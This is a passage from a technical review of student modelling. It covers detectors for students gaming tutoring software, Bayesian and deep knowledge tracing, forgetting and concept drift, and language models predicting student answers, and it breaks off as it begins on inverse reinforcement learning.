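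Baker and colleagues doubted that the eight were simply bored, because they spent about as much time on other off-task behaviour (15%) as students who never gamed (14%). They suggested two other explanations. Some students may care more about finishing the exercises than learning from them. Others may have decided after early failures that they have no aptitude for the subject, and so avoid the steps they find hardest. The 2004 data did not show which explanation was right. The group returned to the first explanation in *Do Performance Goals Lead Students to Game the System?*. A later project summary, *Baker Choices in LE Space*, reports that students' stable goals and attitudes predict gaming only weakly, and that their passing moods and the design of the lesson matter more. If so, a tutor should treat engagement as something that can change within a lesson rather than a fixed trait of the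 student.

Gaming the tutor by clicking through its hints also lowered a student's skill estimate. Levin, Baker and colleagues explain in *Evaluating Gaming Detector Model Robustness Over Time* (2022) that in 2005 the tutor counted a hint request on the first attempt at a step as a wrong answer. The tutor responded to low estimates by assigning more exercises on the same skill, which was the opposite of what a student gaming to finish sooner wanted.

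### Using time and context to interpret an answer

Human observers are too expensive to put in every classroom, but tutoring software already records how long each answer takes. Beck (2004), in *Using response times to model student disengagement*, used those times and whether each answer was right to calculate the probability that a student was actively trying. In a 2005 paper he called this method *engagement tracing*. He tested it on records from 231 students who had used a reading tutor in 2002–2003, and his best measure of disengagement had a correlation of −0.25 with how much they learned. The correlation was weak, but the method needed only data the tutor already collected.

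Beck also found that he could model disengagement better by estimating each student's proficiency at the same time. This makes sense because a very quick answer can come from a student who is guessing or from one who finds the question easy. Similarly, a skill estimate that ignores effort can mistake a student who has stopped trying for one who doesn't know the material.

Standard BKT has one slip rate and one guess rate for each skill, whatever the student was doing at the time. In 2008, Baker, Corbett and Vincent Aleven instead estimated how likely each answer was to be a slip or a guess.

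The researchers first went through old records and used the two answers after each one to judge whether it reflected what the student knew. For example, suppose a student whose estimate is 0.62 gets a problem wrong. Under the invented parameters from the previous section's algebra example, the error considered alone has a 17% chance of being a slip. Bayes' rule raises that to 49% if the next two answers are right and lowers it to below 1% if both are wrong. The researchers then trained a second model to predict these probabilities from information available at the moment of the answer, such as how long the student took and whether they had recently asked for help. A tutor could use this second model during a lesson, before the student has given the next two answers.

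The method predicted students' later answers in the tutor better than ordinary BKT. But Baker, Goldstein and Heffernan (2010) report in *Detecting the Moment of Learning* that its original form was worse at predicting scores on a separate test, although using the slip estimates in other ways could improve those predictions.

The method also has trouble with a student who stays bored. Suppose the student whose estimate had reached 0.98 types nonsense for three problems. The method calculates only an 11% chance that the first error is a slip, because the next two answers are also wrong. It treats persistent boredom as ignorance, and the second model then learns from that label. Looking at context helps most when a student is careless once and then keeps working.

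### Estimating knowledge and engagement together

A tutor could instead treat engagement as a second hidden state that lasts for a while and affects several answers. Johns and Woolf (2006), in *A Dynamic Mixture Model to Detect Student Motivation and Proficiency*, did this for high school students using a geometry tutor. For proficiency they used *item response theory*, a family of models from educational testing in which the chance of a right answer depends on the student's ability and the difficulty of the question. They added a motivation state that could change from one question to the next. In outline, the chance of a right answer becomes a mixture:

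$$P(\text{right}) = P(\text{trying}) \times P(\text{right} \mid \text{ability, difficulty}) + P(\text{not trying}) \times g$$

Here $g$ is the chance of getting the question right without trying, which does not depend on ability, so a wrong answer from a student who is probably not trying is weak evidence about their ability. The model inferred motivation from whether the student answered in under four seconds, used every available hint, or did neither, which it treated as normal. Johns and Woolf found that their model's estimates of ability fell less after gaming than those of a model without the motivation state. However, their model gave each student a single fixed ability, so it could not represent learning during the session.

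Schultz and Arroyo (2014), in *Tracing Knowledge and Engagement in Parallel in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, combined the motivation half of that model with BKT. In their model, *Knowledge and Affect Tracing* (KAT), knowledge and engagement can both change after every problem. Both affect whether the answer is right, but only engagement affects whether the student games. KAT has separate slip, guess and gaming probabilities for engaged and disengaged students. The gaming probability for engaged students allows for those who happen to do something that looks like gaming.

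An example with invented numbers shows what the extra state does. As in the earlier example, engaged students who know the rule slip 10% of the time, and those who don't know it guess correctly 20% of the time. Disengaged students choose at random among four options, so they are right 25% of the time whether or not they know the rule. Disengaged students game on 70% of problems, and engaged students on 5%. The tutor estimates a 98% chance that a student knows the rule and a 90% chance that the student is engaged, and then the student gets a problem wrong.

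If the student also gamed, the likeliest explanation is that they know the rule and are not trying. Its probability is 0.98 × 0.10 × 0.75 × 0.70, or about 0.051, which is eight times the other three combinations of knowledge and engagement put together. The table gives the estimates before any learning step:

| Model and behaviour | Knows the rule | Is engaged |
|---|---|---|
| BKT, any behaviour | 0.86 | not estimated |
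| KAT, normal behaviour | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| KAT, gaming | 0.97 | 0.09 |

KAT can distinguish a student who has stopped trying from one who has forgotten only because it has a second observation. When the student behaves normally, KAT's estimate of knowledge is close to BKT's.

The calculation also assumes that knowledge and engagement start out unrelated, but Baker and colleagues had found that students who often gamed the system knew very little. Schultz and Arroyo's second version, KAT2, therefore let a student's knowledge affect their chance of becoming engaged or disengaged.

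### The student who seemed to unlearn

The fullest test of these models is Schultz's master's thesis, *Tracing Knowledge and Engagement in Parallel by Observing Behavior* (2015). It begins with a student whose BKT estimate for one skill dropped partway through a session, as if they were unlearning it. The logs showed that after the seventh problem, the student had clicked through all the multiple-choice options without trying to answer correctly. Schultz had used a version of BKT that allows forgetting, so the model could treat the errors as forgetting. Disallowing forgetting would not have fixed the estimate, as the previous section's example of the bored student showed.

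Schultz then compared the models on records from two mathematics tutors. The ASSISTments data covered five skills, with 283 to 713 students each, and the Wayang Outpost data covered four topics, with about 270 students each. Schultz used only the first five problems, because struggling students see more problems and would otherwise have dominated the data. Schultz defined gaming as Johns and Woolf had, but also counted making more than three attempts at a problem and, in Wayang Outpost, skipping a problem.

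In ASSISTments, students had to get three answers in a row right to finish, so Schultz expected less gaming there. That was correct for three of the skills, but students gamed on about 30% of problems in "Circle Graph" and 35% in "Equations", more than in any Wayang Outpost topic.

In the first comparison, Schultz did not allow for forgetting, reasoning that five problems in one session leave little time to forget. Plain BKT predicted the next answer best in all nine topics. The errors below are root mean squared errors. A perfect model would score 0, and one that always predicted 50% would score 0.5.

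| Topic | Share of gaming | BKT | KAT | Johns and Woolf's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box and Whisker | 13% | 0.426 | 0.468 | 0.495 |
| Circle Graph | 30% | 0.433 | 0.507 | 0.524 |
| Equations | 35% | 0.474 | 0.484 | 0.498 |
| Perimeter | 15% | 0.499 | 0.507 | 0.510 |

Tracking engagement didn't help most where students gamed most, as it should have if it improved predictions, and KAT did especially badly on "Circle Graph". One likely reason is that KAT has eleven parameters even without forgetting, compared with BKT's four, and Schultz was fitting them to at most five answers per student. KAT did predict gaming better than Johns and Woolf's model did in most topics.

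Schultz and Arroyo also built a smaller model, Knowledge Tracing with Behavior (KTB), described in *Expanding Knowledge Tracing to Prediction of Gaming Behaviors*. It has a single hidden state that affects both the answers and the gaming. They label this state "knowledge" but acknowledge that it combines knowledge and engagement. With forgetting allowed in both models, KTB predicted answers better than BKT in most topics, but the difference was tiny (0.425 against 0.427 for "Box and Whisker") and statistically significant only for "Circle Graph".

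The clearest sign that disengagement was being confused with forgetting came from the "Perimeter" topic. BKT's average estimate of knowledge fell throughout the five problems, as if the whole group were forgetting how to find a perimeter while practising it. Estimated engagement also fell in a separate model that tracked only engagement. KTB's estimate dropped after the first problem and then stayed roughly level. Schultz concluded that the loss of engagement might be contributing to the apparent unlearning.

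That reading is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. On "Perimeter", BKT's predictions were right 51.7% of the time, while always predicting the more common outcome would have been right 52.9% of the time. The engagement model predicted gaming with 74.5% accuracy, the same as always predicting no gaming. Both falling curves therefore came from models that did no better than a constant guess on this topic. A third possible cause is problem difficulty. Wayang Outpost adjusts the difficulty of its problems to the student, and Schultz points out, in discussing another topic, that harder problems can hide learning from a model that ignores difficulty. They could also make knowledge appear to fall on "Perimeter".

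The individual student is better evidence than the group average, because there Schultz could check the cause in the logs.

### Good predictions with the wrong explanation

A student who has forgotten a skill and one who has stopped trying will both probably get the next question wrong. A model can predict that error without identifying its cause, which is why BKT could mistake boredom for ignorance and still predict answers best.

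After the three careless answers in the worked example, BKT's estimate of the student's knowledge is 0.26, which implies a 38% chance that the next answer will be right. A model that detected the random clicking would predict 25%. These predictions are so close that it would take a lot of data to tell them apart. The gap would be much larger if the student came back the next day and paid attention. BKT would still predict 38%, while a model that tracked knowledge and effort separately would predict nearly 90%. Schultz's five problems probably all fell within one session, so the data contained few such cases.

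These scores understate how much the explanation matters to the tutor, because the right response depends on it. A student who has forgotten the rule needs to see it again, while one who is bored may need a harder problem or a break. KTB's combined state reduces the false forgetting, but a low value can still mean either forgetting or boredom, so it doesn't help a tutor choose between these responses.

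Schultz also looked at the models' estimates for individual students. One student got every question in the "Area" topic wrong but never gamed. A teacher would probably say that this student was trying and needed help. Of the six models that estimated engagement, only KAT and the separate engagement model ever put this student's above 50%. The other four made the opposite error from before, as their estimates treated a struggling student as one who had given up. But KAT's estimate of the student's knowledge went up after the first wrong answer.

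These errors result partly from how the models define their hidden states. In one variant, each hidden state affected both the answers and the gaming. Its estimates of knowledge and engagement came out almost identical because nothing in the model determined which state was which. KAT2 did so badly on the ASSISTments data that for three of the five skills, reversing its predictions would have matched or beaten always predicting the more common outcome, perhaps because its states had swapped meanings during fitting. Labeling a variable "engagement" does not ensure that it measures engagement, and later work on goal inference proves a much more general result of this kind.

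The behavioural evidence was also less independent than the models assumed. Both tutors mark a problem wrong as soon as a student asks for a hint, so clicking through every hint counts as both a wrong answer and a sign of gaming. Schultz recommended instead recording how long a student waits before doing anything and whether they first try an answer or ask for a hint.

Overall, Schultz favoured either KTB or two separate models, one for knowledge and one for engagement. Separate models are easier to fit, but careless answers still lower the knowledge estimate unless someone corrects it using the engagement estimate.

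### What engagement leaves out

All of these models define engagement relative to the tutor's goal, so they record whether a student is trying to solve the exercise. They have no variable for what a student who isn't trying is doing instead.

The student who clicked through the options may have wanted to finish before the bell, avoid looking slow, or see what the tutor would do. Someone who goes straight to the last hint may want to learn and be using the answer as a worked example. Baker and colleagues' two explanations for gaming also describe students with different goals, one to finish and the other to avoid failure. KAT would classify both as disengaged. Schultz suggested adding more specific states, such as frustration and interest, which would help a tutor decide how to respond. But these are feelings, and a frustrated student can have any of the goals above.

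This may be enough for a tutor, whose job is to bring the student back to the exercise. An assistant whose users choose their own tasks also needs to know what they intend. The developer who disabled the certificate check was working hard to get an application running, so an engagement detector would have found nothing unusual. The assistant still would not have known whether the developer meant to give up security.

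### Later models, and detectors that go out of date

Researchers have kept developing joint models. *Knowledge or Gaming?* describes one for tutors that let students try a question several times. The model measures gaming directly from the pattern of attempts. For questions with only one attempt, it infers the likely amount of gaming from other students' records.

In *Modeling Learner Heterogeneity*, Zhang and Wang (2018) combined the answers and response times of 585 undergraduates who were learning to rotate shapes mentally. Their examples show why neither measure is enough on its own. Two students worked at nearly the same high speed in the first and last parts of the course, but one had low scores in both parts and the other had full marks. A third student sped up and became more accurate, which looks like learning, while a fourth had apparently switched to random guessing by the end.

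In Zhang and Wang's model, a disengaged student has a fixed chance of answering correctly and learns nothing until they re-engage, whereas in BKT even an inattentive student learns something. But Zhang and Wang's model assigns one level of engagement to each block of ten questions, so it cannot properly represent a student who gives up halfway through one.

*Modeling Nonlinear Ability Trajectories and Learner Heterogeneity in Online Learning* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, June 2026) proposes a model in which engagement affects how a student's ability changes from one unit of a course to the next. The effect need not be linear, so a little more effort could matter a great deal at one level of engagement and hardly at all at another. The model addresses how effort leads to learning, not whether a particular wrong answer came from a lack of effort.

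A model that infers engagement from behaviour can also go out of date if disengaged students start to behave differently. This is an example of *concept drift*, a change across a population in how observed data relate to outcomes. Levin and colleagues looked for it in gaming detectors by training four kinds of model on 2005 records from the Carnegie Mellon tutor and testing them on 2021 records from its commercial successor. Each score below is the probability that a detector ranks a random example of gaming above a random example of other behaviour, so guessing would score 0.5.

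| Detector | Trained and tested on 2005 data | Trained and tested on 2021 data | Trained on 2005, tested on 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Random forest | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.51 |
| XGBoost | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.33 |
| Neural network | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.40 |

The random forest and XGBoost, which both combine many decision trees, scored highest within each period. When the models were trained on the old data and tested on the new, the random forest did no better than chance, and XGBoost and the neural network tended to rate ordinary work as more likely to be gaming than actual gaming was. Only the single decision tree avoided a large drop in its score. The 2021 sample contained just 31 examples of gaming, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the drops for the other three models were large and statistically significant.

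Levin and colleagues could not tell how much of the change came from the students and how much from the software. By 2021 the tutor made students wait a few seconds between hints, and only the final hint counted as a wrong answer. Its developers had also expanded the list of common mistakes it recognised. The old XGBoost detector relied heavily on whether an error was on that list, probably because unusual errors suggest random guessing, so it could classify the same wrong answer differently in 2021.

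The detectors that failed had done well when tested on new students from the same year, so that test would not have revealed the problem. Keeping a gaming detector current also takes a lot of work, because someone has to read new records and label the gaming by hand. BKT needs no such labeling, because developers can refit it from the answers a tutor already collects.

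## From 2015: deep knowledge tracing and skill that changes

In the models described so far, a researcher decides which hidden states a student has, such as mastery of a skill or a willingness to try. Piech, Bassen and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Knowledge Tracing*, instead had a neural network learn the hidden states. In their tests, *deep knowledge tracing* (DKT) predicted students' answers much better than Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT), but DKT's estimate of a student is much harder to interpret.

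### From one answer to the next prediction

DKT uses a *recurrent neural network* to read a student's answers to exercises one at a time. The network carries forward a list of numbers, called its hidden state, from one answer to the next.

If a tutor has three exercises, DKT can represent each answer as a list of six numbers, one 1 and five 0s. The first three places stand for right answers to exercises 1, 2 and 3, and the last three for wrong answers. A right answer to exercise 2 is (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and a wrong one is (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0). Piech and colleagues also tried encoding the exercise and the result separately, but the predictions got worse. For tutors with many exercises, they replaced the lists with shorter random ones.

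If $x_t$ is the encoded answer and $h_{t-1}$ is the hidden state before it, the simplest version of the network computes the new state as

$$h_t = \tanh(W_{hx}x_t + W_{hh}h_{t-1} + b_h)$$

The $W$ terms are tables of weights, $b_h$ is a list of constants, and tanh squeezes each result into the range from −1 to 1. The new state therefore combines the latest answer with a summary of everything before it. A second step turns the state into predictions:

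$$y_t = \sigma(W_{yh}h_t + b_y)$$

Here $\sigma$ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, so $y_t$ contains one probability for every exercise in the tutor, including those the student has never tried.

Training compares one of these probabilities with what happened next. If the student goes on to exercise $q_{t+1}$, and $a_{t+1}$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the loss for that student is

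$$\text{Loss} = -\sum_t \left[a_{t+1}\log p_t + (1-a_{t+1})\log(1-p_t)\right]$$

where $p_t$ is the entry in $y_t$ for exercise $q_{t+1}$. A prediction of 0.9 costs 0.11 if the student gets the exercise right and 2.30 if they get it wrong. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the total over many students.

Piech and colleagues got their main results with a more elaborate kind of network, *long short-term memory* (LSTM), whose units hold their values until a "forget gate" clears them. The gate controls the network's memory and does not represent a student forgetting.

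### How much of the improvement was real?

Piech and colleagues scored each model by its *AUC*, the measure also used for the gaming detectors. In this case, AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher prediction than a randomly chosen wrong one. On records from 15,931 students using ASSISTments, DKT scored 0.86, compared with 0.67 for standard BKT and 0.69 for the best published variant. On data from Khan Academy, an online learning site, DKT scored 0.85 and BKT 0.68. Predictions based only on how often students got each exercise right would have scored 0.63.

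In *How Deep is Knowledge Tracing?*, Khajah, Lindsey and Mozer (2016) looked for patterns in student data that DKT was using and BKT missed. They suspected that recent answers were more informative than old ones, that the order of exercises mattered, that some skills were related, and that some students did better at everything. BKT can't use most of this because it handles each skill separately. In the ASSISTments data, students' accuracy on the skills they had already studied correlated at 0.39 with their accuracy on the next skill.

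They then gave BKT three extensions from earlier research, including some of their own. One allowed students to forget, another gave each student an overall ability that changed their slip and guess rates, and a third regrouped the exercises into skills that better fitted the data. With all three, BKT did about as well as DKT:

| Data | Extended BKT | DKT |
|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments mathematics | 0.83 | 0.86 |
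| Simulated students | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| College engineering | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Middle-school Spanish | 0.85 | 0.84 |

When Khajah and colleagues ran standard BKT on the ASSISTments data, they got an AUC of 0.73 instead of the earlier 0.67, probably because the earlier figure was calculated differently. That difference accounted for about a third of DKT's original advantage, and allowing for forgetting in BKT removed roughly another half.

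Other researchers questioned the result. According to KT Learning Lab's *Module 4* course slides, Xiong and colleagues reported in 2016 that the DKT study had used the same data points for training and testing. *Back to the Basics* (2016) found that extended item response models outperformed neural networks.

Khajah and colleagues concluded that DKT's strength was its flexibility, not a new way of representing knowledge. That flexibility is still useful because DKT did not require them to study the data and choose an extension for each weakness, as they had to with BKT. But DKT also had roughly 250,000 adjustable numbers for 50 skills, compared with 200 for BKT, and it is hard to say what any one of DKT's numbers means.

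### Why the hidden state is not a measure of skill

DKT's loss depends only on how well the network predicts answers. If a student's boredom, tiredness or general ability shows in the record and helps predict the next answer, training will tend to encode it in the hidden state. The loss does not reward the network for keeping these influences separate from skill.

The prediction formula shows what the state does contain. For a single exercise $j$, it is

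$$P(\text{right on } j) = \sigma(w_j \cdot h_t + b_j)$$

The constant $b_j$ acts like the easiness of the exercise, and the weights $w_j$ determine how much each number in the state matters for it. In *Deep Knowledge Tracing is an implicit dynamic multidimensional item response theory model*, Vie and Kashima (2023) interpret DKT this way, as a model of several abilities that change over time. They also found that a simpler way of turning the state into predictions could work better. Interpreting the numbers as abilities does not establish which skills, if any, they represent. Swapping two numbers in the state, along with all their weights, would leave every prediction the same, so a researcher would have to compare each number with other evidence to find out what it represented.

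*Extending Deep Knowledge Tracing* (2019) therefore had to estimate each skill from DKT's predictions, by averaging the predicted chance of a right answer over every item a student had answered for that skill. The average is usable, but it estimates performance. If the network has picked up signs that a student is bored, the average will fall even though the student knows as much as before. In the original DKT, the predicted chance of success also sometimes fell after a right answer or rose after a wrong one, and later researchers modified the method to reduce this.

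DKT's performance also depends on what it has to predict. In *Deep Learning vs. Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, Mao, Lin and Chi compared BKT with an LSTM on data from a physics tutor and a probability tutor. BKT was better at predicting students' final test scores, while the LSTM was better at predicting how much they had gained from the course.

An experiment by Piech and colleagues shows why the difference between performance and knowledge matters. They used DKT to simulate students and test ways of ordering exercises, and found that practising one topic at a time worked better than mixing topics. Khajah and colleagues cite experiments in which real students did better with mixed topics. Piech and colleagues measured success by DKT's predictions of later answers, so a short-lived benefit from recent practice could count as knowledge.

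### A falling estimate in a model without forgetting

*Skill drift* is a change in one person's skill over time, through learning or forgetting. Standard BKT allows only learning, yet its estimate can still fall sharply. Suppose a student has just reached the mastery threshold of 0.95. The guess rate is 0.20, the slip rate 0.10 and the learning rate 0.15, and the student gets the next two problems wrong:

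| Answer | Estimate before | After Bayes' rule | After the learning step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Wrong | 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.38 |

As with the bored student in the earlier example, the fall from 0.95 to 0.38 means the student probably never knew the skill, not that they forgot it.

The same numbers give the probability that the student knew the skill before the first error. The probability that the student knew it and slipped twice is 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.0095. The probability that the student did not know it and made both errors is 0.05 × 0.80 × (0.15 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.80) = 0.0278, which includes the chance of learning the skill after the first error and then slipping. Given both errors, the model's probability that the student knew the skill beforehand is 0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.0278), or about 0.25.

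Mohammad Khajah's *Supercharging BKT with Multidimensional Generalizable IRT and Skill Discovery* calls this kind of backward-looking estimate *smoothed*, because it uses later answers as well as earlier ones. A *filtered* estimate, such as the 0.95, uses only the answers so far. A tutor has to act on filtered estimates, but smoothed ones are better for working out afterwards what a student knew and when.

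Even without forgetting, BKT can reverse its inference that a student has learned a skill. If the estimated probability is 0.95, two errors are enough to bring it below 0.5. Khajah and colleagues wrote in 2016 that even a long run of failures cannot change the estimate after BKT has made that inference, but this is true only if the estimate is exactly 1.

### Adding forgetting

To let students lose a skill, BKT needs a fifth number, the forgetting rate $F$. This is the probability that a student who knows the skill no longer knows it at the next step. If $P$ is the estimate after Bayes' rule, the new estimate becomes

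$$L_{\text{new}} = P(1-F) + (1-P)T$$

The first term covers students who knew the skill and kept it, and the second covers those who have just learned it. Setting $F$ to zero gives the original equation.

A small forgetting rate can have a large effect on mastery learning. With $F$ at 0.05 and the other numbers as above, no run of right answers can raise the estimate much above 0.94, because the model includes some forgetting at every step. A tutor that required 0.95 would never let anyone move on. With $F$ at 0.02, the limit is about 0.98, so a student can reach that threshold.

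Khajah and colleagues applied forgetting at every exercise, including exercises on other skills. If a student does ten exercises on other topics before returning to this one, there are eleven steps at which they could forget, and the chance of having forgotten is

$$1-(1-F)^{11}$$

or about 20% when $F$ is 0.02. This lets the order of exercises affect the estimate. But it measures time in exercises, so a summer holiday with no exercises in it counts for no more than the pause between two consecutive questions.

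### Using the time since the last practice

Qiu's *Leveraging Influential Factors into the Knowledge Tracing Model* (2012) points out that standard knowledge tracing has no mechanism for memory decay. Qiu and colleagues had earlier proposed a simple one, KT-Forget. 1cademy's *The KT-Forget* explains that the model allows forgetting only when a student returns on a new day.

This can change the explanation for the two errors. Suppose a student finishes one day at 0.95 and makes both errors the next morning, and that students have a 30% chance of forgetting the skill overnight. That rate is invented and quite high. The table compares the result with those from standard BKT and from a forgetting rate of 0.02 at every exercise.

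| Model | Knows the skill after both errors | Knew the skill before them |
|---|---|---|
| No forgetting | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Forgetting at every exercise (0.02) | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Forgetting overnight (0.30) | 0.20 | 0.86 |

The three models use the same answers and differ only in what they assume about time. All three estimate that the student probably does not know the skill now. But the overnight model gives an 86% chance that the student knew it the day before, because forgetting is a much more likely explanation than two slips. A tutor might respond to that estimate with a quick reminder, and to the other two with a full lesson.

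Students may also make mistakes after a break because they are rusty, not because they have forgotten the skill. 1cademy's *KT-Slip Model* describes a version in which rusty students slip more often on the first question of the day and then return to normal. The second question should help distinguish the two explanations, since a student who has forgotten will probably keep making mistakes. Badrinath and colleagues report that in Qiu and colleagues' data, students answered less accurately the longer they had been away, and that forgetting explained this better than extra slips did.

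However, according to 1cademy's *Discussions and Future Work*, KT-Forget worked very well on data from the Carnegie Mellon tutor but failed on data from ASSISTments. Khajah and colleagues later got their large improvement on ASSISTments data by allowing forgetting at every exercise. The two studies may have used different records, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that their forgetting rate reflected something other than overnight memory loss.

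Khajah and colleagues suggest one candidate, the student's engagement. If engagement changes slowly, a student who was distracted on the last question will probably be distracted on the next. A model with a forgetting rate gives more weight to recent answers, so it can predict a run of careless errors even when the student has forgotten nothing. The student who seemed to unlearn in Schultz's data is a similar case. Khajah and colleagues were also puzzled that combining forgetting with student ability did no better on ASSISTments than either extension alone. That would make sense if both extensions were partly capturing the same thing.

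Other models use the timing of practice in more detail. Mohammad Khajah describes DASH, which counts a student's successes and failures over the past hour, day, week and month, and uses those counts to calculate the chance of a right answer. A success from this morning can count for more than one from last month. *DAS3H* (2019) extends the idea by allowing the rates of learning and forgetting to vary by skill, and it outperformed competing models on three educational datasets.

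These methods still rely on what happens inside the tutor. A student may read a textbook over the weekend and come back knowing more, but KT-Forget can only lower the estimate during the gap. This limitation matters more for an assistant whose user returns after several months, because most of the user's learning and forgetting in that time will have happened elsewhere.

### When the model goes out of date

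A model can also go wrong when no individual student has changed. Its slip, guess and learning rates describe the students and software that produced the training data. If a new interface makes typing errors more common, students will slip more often even though they know just as much. Suppose the true slip rate rises from 0.10 to 0.20. One wrong answer should then lower an estimate of 0.95 to about 0.83, before any learning step, but a model with the old rate will lower it to 0.70 and so underestimate the skill of students who use the new interface.

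This is concept drift, which also affected the gaming detectors in the previous section. It changes the relationship between knowledge and answers for everyone, so the developers need to refit the model. For skill drift, such as one student forgetting something, the tutor should instead update its estimate of that student.

In *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models*, Lee, Frenk and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly several models went out of date. They used records from an online learning platform covering the school years 2019–20 to 2023–24. The number of records varied greatly from year to year, so they drew ten samples of 50,000 assignment logs from each year. A log contains one student's work on one assigned set of problems. They trained each model on one sample and tested it on other samples from the same year and every later year.

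They tested BKT with forgetting, DKT and *performance factors analysis*, a simpler method that predicts success from how many right and wrong answers a student has given on each skill. They also tested two *attention* models, which learn how much weight to give each earlier answer when predicting the next one. One identified problems only by skill, and the other by the exact exercise. The last two columns below come from straight lines that Lee and colleagues fitted to the scores.

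| Model | Adjustable numbers | AUC in the training year | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| BKT with forgetting | 2,012 | 0.84 | −0.010 |
| Performance factors analysis | 1,208 | 0.73 | −0.015 |
| DKT | 734,026 | 0.74 | −0.020 |
| Attention, by skill | 262,982 | 0.88 | −0.028 |
| Attention, by exercise | 12,400,658 | 0.92 | −0.049 |

Over four years, BKT lost about 0.03, performance factors analysis about 0.05 and the exercise-level attention model about 0.17. (One passage of the paper says every model lost at least 0.05, but BKT's final score of 0.82 fits a loss of 0.03 better.) The exercise-level model was the best in its first year but probably worse than BKT by the fifth. BKT also beat DKT throughout, reversing the 2015 result, although Lee and colleagues used different data and gave BKT a forgetting rate.

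Size alone does not explain the losses, because the skill-level attention model had fewer parameters than DKT and still declined faster. Lee and colleagues suspect the attention mechanism, which can pick up patterns that span a long stretch of a student's work. These patterns may stop holding when a school changes its curriculum or teaches skills in a different order. This explanation is plausible, but it remains a guess because the study included only two attention models.

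The study also can't show what changed. Its years included the pandemic, the platform had far fewer students at the end than at its peak, and the share of correct answers fell from 73% to 66%. Some of the loss may reflect a different mix of students or assignments rather than a change in how knowledge relates to answers. A developer would want to refit the model in either case.

### Asking a language model to predict the next answer

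A developer can also trace a student's knowledge by putting their record of answers into a language model's prompt and asking whether the next answer will be right. In studies from 2025 and 2026, models without further training on student data mostly did this badly.

*Problems With Large Language Models for Learner Modelling* (Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared DKT with Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, on ASSISTments data. DKT had an AUC of 0.83, and Llama had 0.69. *Fine-tuning* (further training on examples of the task) raised Llama's AUC to 0.77 but took nearly 198 hours of heavy computing. Llama's estimates also often moved the wrong way, falling after right answers or rising after wrong ones. A rise after a wrong answer can be reasonable for a beginner, but a fall after a right answer is hard to defend.

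The prompts in that study gave Llama the name of each skill and an ID number for each question, but not the question itself. This removed most of what a language model could contribute, because it can't infer from a number like 3948 why a problem might be hard.

Including the question text did not solve the problem for models without fine-tuning. Bhattacharyya, Mitton and colleagues (2026), in *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate*, most of them at the education company Eedi, tested several models on 1,600 students, predicting 40 answers for each. Always predicting a right answer would have been correct 66.5% of the time:

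| Model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Attention-based knowledge tracing | 72.7% |
| DKT | 71.8% |
| Llama 1B, fine-tuned | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 66.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 58.6% |

Bhattacharyya and colleagues estimated that serving 100,000 students would cost less than $2 a year with the specialised models and between $1,230 and $24,741 with the language models.

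Worden, Heffernan and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational ASSIST*, gave four larger models richer records, including the questions, the students' actual answers, their use of hints and the time of each attempt. The best model beat the strategy of always predicting a right answer by only about five percentage points. The models also tended to overestimate how often students would answer correctly. Llama 3.3 70B predicted only 12.6% of wrong answers, so a tutor relying on it would miss most of the students who needed help. By contrast, Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that their models' predictions did not reflect that students generally get more answers right than wrong.

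Fine-tuned models did considerably better. Norris, Gal and Bulathwela (2025), in *Next Token Knowledge Tracing*, fine-tuned Llama models with one and three billion parameters on mathematics records from Eedi that included the text of each question. Their method outperformed DKT and newer neural models, and generalised much better to students and questions that were not in the training data. Question text should help most with new questions, because a model that identifies questions only by number has no information about a question that was not in its training data.

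Together, the studies suggest that fine-tuning matters more than size, at least for the models they tested. Bhattacharyya and colleagues' fine-tuned model, with only a billion parameters, came within a percentage point of DKT, while Worden and colleagues' far larger models barely beat a constant guess. But the tests differed, and none of the studies included the strongest models available by late 2026, which may do much better from a prompt alone.

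Even much more accurate predictions would not solve the problem with DKT's hidden state. Norris and colleagues trained their models only to predict whether the next word in the record should be "Correct" or "Incorrect". As in DKT, anything that helps predict that word can affect the result, including a gap in the student's knowledge or a wish to finish quickly.

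## 2015 to 2020: inferring goals from people with mistaken beliefs

Knowledge tracing takes the goal from the exercise and estimates the student's skill. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) instead infers a person's goal from their actions. It represents the goal as a *reward*, a number attached to each outcome that is higher for outcomes the person wants more. IRL usually assumes that people know what their actions will do and choose nearly the best one, apart from random noise. Between 2015 and 2020, several research groups dropped the assumption that people know what their actions will do.

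### Skill and goals in one choice rule

Most of this work uses the same rule for how people choose. In situation $s$, the probability that a person takes action $a$ rises with $Q(s,a)$, the value they expect from it:

$$P(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$$

The number $\beta$ controls the noise. At zero the person chooses at random, and at high values they almost always take the action that looks best to them. The expected value comes from a second formula:

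$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \hat{T}(s' \mid s,a)\,[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')]$$

Here $\hat{T}$ is the person's *internal model* of what their actions will do. It gives the probability they assign to action $a$ leading to situation $s'$. $R$ is the reward for getting there, $V$ is what they expect to gain afterwards, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

$R$ represents the person's goal. Their skill is split between $\hat{T}$, which describes what they know, and $\beta$, which describes how reliably they act on it. Standard IRL replaces $\hat{T}$ with the true effects of each action, so it can only represent a lack of skill as noise, and under this rule noise rarely produces serious mistakes.

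The developer who disabled the certificate check shows what goes wrong. Suppose fixing the certificate takes one unit of effort more than disabling the check. Let $w$ be how bad the developer thinks it would be to expose users to interception, and $b$ how likely they think it is that the setting does so. Disabling the check then looks better to them by $1 - wb$. With invented values and $\beta$ at 2, the rule gives:

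| Developer | $w$ | $b$ | Advantage of disabling | Chance of disabling |
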